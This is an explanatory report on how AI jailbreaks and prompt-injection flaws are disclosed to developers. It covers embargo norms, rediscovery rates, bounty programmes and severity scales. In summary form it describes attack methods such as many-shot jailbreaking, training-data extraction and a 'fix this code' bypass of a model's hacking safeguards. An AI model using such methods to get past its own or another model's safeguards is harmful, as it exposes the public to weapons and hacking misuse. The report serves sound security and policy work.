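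An embargo gives the developer time to repair a flaw before most attackers hear of it, and the deadline discourages delay. Researchers commonly allow up to 90 days, a period that Google's Project Zero team popularised, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In the economic model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a body acting in the public interest sets the deadline, which affects how quickly and how well the vendor repairs the flaw. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises earlier work of this kind, which concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best for society.

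Disclosing that a flaw exists without publishing the method can warn customers and regulators while giving attackers less help. This suits jailbreaks, because the full method may be a few lines of text that anyone can copy. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that researchers can release anything from a basic result to code or an easy-to-use tool, and that less skilled attackers find the basic result harder to apply. However, less skilled defenders have the same difficulty, and even a basic result often prompts further work that makes the attack easier. Outsiders also can't check a claim if its author withholds the method.

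The case for silence is strongest when a flaw is very dangerous, no good repair exists and nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, sets out the argument for governments, which sometimes keep software flaws secret to use in their own operations. If two people rarely find the same flaw, the software may contain so many flaws that repairing one protects users only a little, or the flaw may be so hard to find that keeping it secret is fairly safe. The opposing argument is that even a small chance of an adversary finding the flaw is too high when the consequences could be severe. A researcher without such operations has much less reason to keep a flaw from the developer, who is usually best placed to repair it.

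### How publication affected patches and attacks

Publication seems to speed up repairs in ordinary software. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Arora and another group, which used records from the SecurityFocus database and CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The group concluded that vendors released patches earlier when disclosure came early, and that they responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. One possible reason is that companies lose market value when a flaw in their software becomes public, as other researchers found.

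Publication also attracts attackers. Arora and colleagues studied traffic from 14 decoy computers, recorded in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The decoys had no real users, so the researchers could identify attacks by matching the traffic to known patterns. They tracked attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. In a simple comparison, a published flaw drew 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than one that was still secret. The increase was only about 0.11 in a regression that controlled for fixed differences between the flaws.

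Attackers can learn from patches too. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when the vendor released a patch at the same time, compared with 40 days when it did not. The overall effect of patches is less clear, because they were associated with fewer attacks in the simple comparison but more in the regression.

Attackers also targeted some flaws before anyone had published them. The researchers recorded 153 cases in which a flaw was attacked during one of the nine periods, and in 37 of those the flaw was still unpublished. But only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked at all, and decoys can't show how criminals choose a particular victim. The study therefore supports the claim that publication attracts attackers better than it supports any estimate of how many.

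A later study of real attacks, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compares flaws that became public immediately with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Earlier attacks still harm defenders, because they are more likely to come before a fix. The effect was larger in periods with many newly reported flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of busy security staff.

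Such periods may become more common. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who warns that AI models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. She wants governments, vendors and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate repairs and invest in automating them.

### How often two people find the same flaw

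An embargo does not protect anyone from an attacker who finds the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 tried to estimate how often such rediscovery happens.

Ablon and Bogart studied rare data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 flaws from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, the code needed to attack them. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.76% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits remained usable for 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaw became public.

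Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used developers' records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that two or more parties had independently reported 12.7% of the flaws. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and in both cases more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In an extreme example, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years.

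The studies measured different things, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. People who report flaws in Chrome may search in similar places with similar tools, while Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit writers look for other kinds of flaw and use other methods. The blogger hboeck objects that Ablon and Bogart's data can't support the 5.76% figure at all, because they would have needed to know every flaw that other groups had found. This is a serious objection to treating the figure as the chance that any attacker has found the flaw, since the data omit rivals who find it and keep quiet. The study by Herr and colleagues has a similar gap, because criminals rarely report what they find to the developer.

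AI tools may have raised the rate considerably since then. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the mailing list discussion that the project now receives maybe a third of its valid security reports more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how Himanshu Anand, a researcher, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get expensive items for free. Ten other people had already reported it over six weeks. These are individual experiences, and the most surprising ones get the most attention. Both also involve ordinary software, and the rate for jailbreaks could be quite different.

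Anand sees these duplicates as a reason to abandon the 90-day norm. But Bagnall points out that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. This makes it more important that all users of the affected software patch at the same time, which requires some private coordination beforehand.

### An illustration with numbers

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any real flaw. Suppose a finder reports a flaw privately and the developer takes T months to repair it. Meanwhile, attackers rediscover it at a constant rate of r per month. The chance that at least one attacker has found it after t months is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the T months gives the expected exposure, which is the average time during which an attacker has the flaw and the developer has not yet repaired it:

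T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

| Rediscovery rate per month (r) | Chance of rediscovery within six months | Expected exposure if the repair takes six months | Expected exposure if the repair takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3% | 0.09 months | 0.02 months |
| 0.02 | 11% | 0.35 months | 0.09 months |
| 0.063 | 31% | 1.0 months | 0.27 months |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4.1 months | 1.4 months |

The lowest rate corresponds to roughly the 5.76% a year that Ablon and Bogart estimated.

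If publishing the flaw forced the developer to repair it in one month, attackers would have the flaw for that whole month. If the flaw were reported privately and repaired in six months, attackers would have it for 0.35 months on average at a monthly rediscovery rate of 0.02, and for 4.1 months at a rate of 0.5. The two options lead to equal exposure at a rate of about 0.063, when there is a 31% chance that an attacker will rediscover the flaw before the private repair.

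This comparison favours publication too much, because publishing a flaw gives it to more attackers than a single rediscovery does. If five attackers use the announcement, the public month gives them five months of access in total, compared with the 4.1 months in the table. However, the formula leaves out every rediscovery after the first. At a rate of 0.5, an average of three attackers find the flaw in six months and have it for about three months each. That adds up to nine months of access, which makes publication better again. At a rate of 0.02, the total is only 0.36 months, so private reporting remains much better.

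A shorter embargo can be better than either extreme. Cutting the repair time from six months to three more than halves the exposure at every rate in the table, without telling any attacker about the flaw. This works only if the developer can make the repair in that time.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute in 2019 over GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI at first released only in part. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI's critics also used arguments from that field, claiming, for example, that attackers could easily build a similar model. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were borrowing conclusions that might not apply to AI.

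One proposal is to compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication and it leads more people to work on a solution. An effective solution must also exist and be easy to get to everyone affected.

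Software flaws usually meet these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to have weaker security benefits in AI than in software.

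Whether to publish a flaw in an AI product or report it privately depends on the kind of flaw. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved ordinary software around the model, and Microsoft could repair the product on its own servers. With a service like this, unlike software that people install themselves, the developer can update a safety classifier for every user at once, and attackers can't study the new version as they would a patch. Publishing after the repair is therefore fairly safe if the repair is complete.

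Fixes for jailbreaks are often partial, as Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 was. A developer may therefore meet the embargo deadline while the jailbreak still works to some extent. The researcher then has to decide how much of the method to publish, since waiting longer may not produce a complete fix.

Jailbreaks can also take much less skill to use than software flaws. The exploit writers in Ablon and Bogart's data took a median of 22 days to turn a software flaw into a working attack. If someone publishes the full text of a jailbreak, a user may only have to paste it into a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, since people could use it to collect dangerous information before developers respond. Users may still lack the knowledge or materials to act on the answers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, though, publishing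 a short prompt greatly enlarges the group of people who can use an attack they could not have discovered.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If the researcher tells only one company, it may fix its model and agree to publication while the others are still exposed. An embargo that covers all the companies prevents this, but it lasts until the slowest one has finished its fix, and more people have to keep the flaw secret.

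Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer can't patch downloaded copies, so delaying publication of a jailbreak doesn't make it safe. Skilled attackers may not need the jailbreak, since they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Publication would mainly help people who can copy a prompt but can't retrain a model. It can also help companies that run such a model in their own products defend themselves, because they can add a classifier.

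Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise each can use the others as an excuse to publish. They do consider the chance that attackers will discover the method independently, so evidence of rediscovery still matters to the decision.

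### Four disclosures in AI

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes one of the first private reports of prompt injection. Preamble, an AI security company, told OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and then kept the matter private. In September another researcher, Riley Goodside, made the attack public (Selvi, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2022). Preamble published its report on 22 September, 142 days after contacting OpenAI. Jon Cefalu, who had found the weakness for the company, explained in a comment on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that Preamble published because the weakness was already in the news and people had used the attack in practice.

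Keeping the flaw private for months seems to have achieved little. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, prompt injection had no quick fix, so the weakness was still there when others found it. Companies that built products on GPT-3 during that time had no warning that could have influenced their designs. An earlier general warning without working examples might have helped them, although it could also have led attackers to the method sooner.

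In the second case, a group of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found a way on 11 July 2023 to make ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and repeat text from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they told OpenAI on 30 August and published after a fixed 90-day deadline. The total delay of 140 days was almost as long as Preamble's, but OpenAI knew about the flaw for only the last 90.

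Within a month, in early August, several other people independently rediscovered part of this attack. They noticed the strange behaviour, and at least one posted about it, but they did not realise that the text came from the training data. By November Nasr and colleagues believed they could publish safely. As far as they knew, the attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested, so the risk to other companies' users was small. Publication also helped other developers by warning them that training a model to behave as a helpful assistant can hide memorised data without removing it.

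Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic published in April 2024, affected models from several developers. The user fills a very long prompt with made-up conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anthropic told rival developers about the technique before publishing it, which gave them time to prepare. Publication then let outside researchers study a weakness that comes with the ability to read long prompts, but it also gave the method to people who could try it on models whose developers had not prepared.

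Anthropic had disputed an earlier claim about Fable 5 by the hobbyist Pliny. In July 2026, Pliny chose to withhold a technique said to be universal. If the technique works, withholding it kept a powerful tool from many people who could not have developed it themselves. It also left outsiders unable to check the claim. Announcing that the technique exists doesn't give developers enough information to block it, so withholding it protects users only until someone else finds it.

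| Case | Who learned of the method first | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3, 2022 | OpenAI | 142 days from private report to Preamble's publication | Others publicised it first, and no complete fix existed |
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days from private report to publication | Others found part of it, but the researchers were first to explain what it revealed |
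| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Anthropic, then rival developers | A head start for rivals before publication | Several developers could prepare before the method became public |
| Pliny's universal technique, 2026 | Pliny | Method withheld | Less help for attackers, but no public way to check the claim |

The four well-known cases show that a private report has limited value when the developer has no good fix. In both cases with a known timetable, other people found at least part of the weakness before the original finders published. Four cases can't show whether publishing or private reporting works better in general, and flaws that were successfully kept secret would not be among them.

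Anthropic could brief its rivals partly because it was a large developer itself. An outside researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to find the right people at each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the confidentiality terms of one company's bug bounty may not clearly allow the researcher to warn the others.

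## How AI developers receive and rate reports

Suppose that in November 2026 Tomas, a doctoral student, finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to help with both biological weapons and hacking. He wants to report it privately. Of these companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes meant for jailbreaks, and their terms depend on whether he reports the biological weapons part or the hacking part.

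### OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, but only through private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI made its temporary bounty permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Tomas would have to give his affiliation and experience when applying, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if OpenAI accepted him.

For the earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full reward, though OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

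Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it produces are. Participants can report at any time and get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public one. Tomas could tell people he had taken part, but he needed Anthropic's consent to describe his jailbreak to anyone outside the programme, even after it was fixed. Anthropic could use and publish his data indefinitely.

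Anthropic's terms for hacking are much more open. In July 2026, after the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5, the company opened a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks that work on that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process for dealing with hacking.

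OpenAI has no equivalent public programme for hacking jailbreaks. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that make a victim's agent leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, so Tomas could try to argue that his finding qualifies.

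If neither company accepted him onto its biology programme, Tomas could still write to Anthropic. Its general bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. In the same policy, Anthropic offers a safe harbour, promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and commits to letting researchers publish after agreeing on the timing. But it wrote these terms for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, so Tomas could not be sure that they would protect him if he reported a jailbreak.

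*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what OpenAI now pays for ordinary software flaws in its own products. The top payment is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak, but it is reserved for exceptional findings. A critical flaw in a core product usually earns at most $30,000 before bonuses.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

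Tomas would have even more trouble at the other three companies, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that all three exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button for rating an answer, they got no acknowledgement and no way to follow up. Google also has a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, where it warns that a complaint may not lead to any action.

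SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether to wait, try someone else or warn the public.

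| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can submit | Top reward | Publication | Warning other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's hacking programme | Hacking, on Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing on the timing | Allowed |
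| Anthropic's email address | Any | Anyone | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's feedback tools | Individual bad answers | Any user | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Any | Anyone | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta's security programme | None | – | – | – | – |

Because his jailbreak works on all five companies' models, Tomas also has to decide whom to tell first. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. But if he takes the jailbreak to Anthropic's biology bounty, the NDA may prevent him from reporting it to the others. He could contact the other companies before signing, but three of them have no suitable channel.

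### Secrecy and its critics

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Posting a jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers, and because fixes are often partial, even a "resolved" jailbreak may be useful to them. Attackers could also learn what to ask from a list of the bounty questions, which are the ones that most worry the developer. Keeping the grading rules secret makes it harder for participants to write attacks that satisfy the grader without producing anything dangerous, as some did in Anthropic's early bounty.

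Google excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. A team that repairs software bugs can't do much with a report that the whole model needs better training. OpenAI seems to share this concern, since its Safety Bug Bounty requires an unlisted flaw to have a specific fix. This is a reason to send jailbreak reports to a different team, but it doesn't justify having no channel for them. Even before a fix is ready, the company can use a report to look for accounts that are already using the method.

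Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep dangerous details secret while a developer works on a fix. They object to NDAs with no end date, which in their view protect companies' reputations more than the public. Under the older norms for software, an embargo lasted only a few months, and the researcher could warn others affected in the meantime. An indefinite NDA also prevents the public from learning how often jailbreaks succeed and how quickly companies respond.

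The terms may also discourage skilled people from reporting at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One user with relevant interests thought an NDA was too much to ask. These comments don't establish how many researchers stay away. But Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market, so it is odd that its own hacking programme pays nothing.

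Their other main complaint is that companies grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. A company that has advertised how well its model withstood testing would be embarrassed to acknowledge a universal jailbreak, so it has a reason to call the finding minor. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has many contacts at the developers. In his experience, they listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for these companies, so it has an interest in how they treat outside findings, but also unusually direct knowledge of the process.

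Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain some of the silence. If a company records that it knew about a danger and someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the record to argue that the company was negligent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that one developer cared about liability in general, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

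### A shared place to report flaws

In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues, who included specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposed a more complete system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted it to cover security problems as well as other flaws in general-purpose AI, such as a model that treats some groups of people unfairly.

The first proposal was a standard flaw report, along with rules for how researchers should behave while testing. A report would record details such as the system's version, what happened, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violated. Researchers could fill in one form instead of working out what each company wants, and companies could sort and compare reports more easily.

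They also asked developers to open broad disclosure programmes and give researchers a legal safe harbour. To protect Tomas, the safe harbour would have to cover more than conventional security research, because he can't show that a jailbreak works without breaking the usage policy. It would still need limits, or a criminal who got caught could claim to have been doing research.

Longpre and colleagues called for a centre to coordinate reports of flaws that affect several developers. It would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including companies that build products on the affected models. Better bounties can't do this on their own, because OpenAI has no duty to protect users of Google's Gemini through its bounty.

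Barton-Cooper and Gleave want individual developers to keep their reporting programmes open all year, cover more kinds of harm and publish the rules for grading severity. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and could alert governments and other affected developers straight away. If a company rated a jailbreak's severity too low, an independent expert could hear an appeal. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

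One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. It would check who a researcher is, grade the report and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, the researcher would receive a reward funded by the developers and could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had reported for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. It would need strong protection against theft because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models.

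In July 2026, researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released a first version of one part of this system. FLARE-AI is a free program for reporting flaws in AI. It sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which already handles reports about ordinary software. Tomas could therefore submit one report and have an experienced organisation contact the companies. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage, and it depends on AI developers' willingness to respond. A company that ignores emails could also ignore CERT/CC, though that would be harder to explain.

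Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement to share information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, Tomas cannot know whether a report to one member will reach the others.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

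Whoever receives a report has to decide how urgent it is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that developers will always have some jailbreaks to rank, because no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved this in June 2026. Companies often rank flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a number from 0 to 10.

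In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for hacking. It wanted developers and governments to have common terms for the risk from a jailbreak, which they had lacked during the dispute over Fable 5. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. Unreliable output lowers the score if the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the parts that work.
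- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A jailbreak that helps with only a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas expertise in hacking belongs under capability gain.
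- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets full marks if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it secret.

The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of four levels: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

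An assessor can raise this initial level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic also mentions jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix and those that become much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Because a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, two assessors who almost agree about that gain could reach very different results. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective for many kinds of attack. An assessor who decides that it gives attackers nothing new will rate it CJS-0. If another sees a small gain and gives it 1 for capability, its high scores on the other three axes also count and could raise it several levels.

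### Log4Shell and the Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could. Capability gain would be high, and the assessor would then score the other axes. Even if the jailbreak worked only for Log4Shell and scored 0 for breadth, the assessor could raise the final level because the flaw was so dangerous.

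If someone used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. Capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials.

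The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 gets opposite ratings on the scale depending on whose account of the facts the assessor accepts. Anthropic held that weaker public models could do the same things, whereas the government considered the bypass a way to reach the abilities of Mythos 5.

| Axis | On Anthropic's assumptions | On the government's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since other models can do the same | 4, since users gain Mythos's hacking abilities |
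| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since the technique worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Intermediate, since the wording was simple but later steps took manual work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full marks for a phrase anyone might type, or 0 for a private report |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, with the exact level depending mainly on discoverability |

The last axis is hard to score because Anthropic's definition supports two different scores for the bypass. Amazon reported it privately, which suggests a score of 0. But the bypass relied on asking the model to "fix this code", which millions of programmers might do anyway. An assessor concerned with public risk should give more weight to how easy the bypass is to find, because an attacker could type the same words even if Amazon told no one else.

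The two sides could not have settled the dispute with the scale alone, but they could have used it to decide what to test. They needed to know whether the technique would make Fable 5 find flaws that other available models could not. Anthropic's published comparison covered only Amazon's examples, so it could not settle this question. The two sides could have tried the technique on much harder programs and used the results to decide whether to rate the capability gain at 0 or higher.

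### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework, meant for use across the industry. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. OpenAI had already written in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that it was working with others on a common rating system. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework before then.

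According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum uses almost the same four axes but scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The Forum adds the two parts to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds very little should not get a high rating just because it is easy to find. This seems to reduce the sudden jump in Anthropic's draft.

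The top scores are also defined differently. In the Forum's framework, a jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model can carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Anthropic compares the result with the work of human experts. The Forum's definition is closer to the government's argument about Fable 5, since an assessor could compare the jailbroken model directly with Mythos 5.

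An assessor who accepted the government's account would therefore give the bypass 3 for capability gain. It would probably score less than 3 for scope, because a 3 requires at least two unrelated kinds of attack, and finding a flaw is closely related to writing an exploit for it. Ease of discovery would also be simpler to judge, because the Forum reserves 0 for techniques that need a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure, and "fix this code" needs none of these. On Anthropic's account, capability gain would still be 0.

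In the Forum's framework, a score of 0 means that the developer should deal with a jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security ratings, though the jailbreak may still be harmful. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score 0 because attackers can already buy that service. It would score higher if the model could organise a more powerful attack than they could buy.

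### Problems with both scales

Both groups rate a jailbreak against the other tools available at the time. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since blocking something that every scanner can do protects nobody. But the ratings go out of date. If another company releases a model that can find the same flaws, a jailbreak could drop from critical to informational without anyone fixing it.

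A jailbreak's rating can depend on how much it adds to the help attackers can already get from other tools. That baseline might include a new model that is available to attackers only because its own safeguards are weak. Each developer could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little, while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. Someone therefore has to track the baseline as well as how much each jailbreak adds to it. A rating should also state its date and the tools the assessor used for comparison.

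Choosing the tools for comparison gives developers a lot of influence over their own grades. A jailbroken model is more likely to get a capability gain of 0 if the assessor compares it with jailbroken versions of public chatbots than with the same chatbots as they normally behave. Anthropic's rule against lowering the initial level helps only after the assessor has chosen the four scores. Publishing the comparison tests would help more, as would the independent appeals that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

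Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern and argues that an independent organisation should maintain the standard. The objection is strong, because the Forum's members would be writing the rules that governments and customers use to judge those members' products. Resilient Cyber recommends OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The writer is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral.

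Some organisations used CVSS scores for years as their main guide to what to repair first. Resilient Cyber argues that this worked poorly because the basic score does not show whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected computer is important. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision process that considers more of the circumstances. Jailbreak scores have the same limitation. A technique is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, so businesses will still have to assess their own systems.

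The scales also leave out half of Tomas's finding. Both would let him get a rating for hacking, but not for biological weapons, where a universal jailbreak could be at least as dangerous. Other scales do cover biology. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes one from the bug bounty company 0DIN, with separate tests for subjects including illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats. Each test scores the model from 0 to 100 on how much prohibited content it gives, and these scores feed into an overall rating from 0 to 10. The content scores don't measure capability gain, because a long answer copied from public sources could contain a lot of prohibited material without helping an attacker much.
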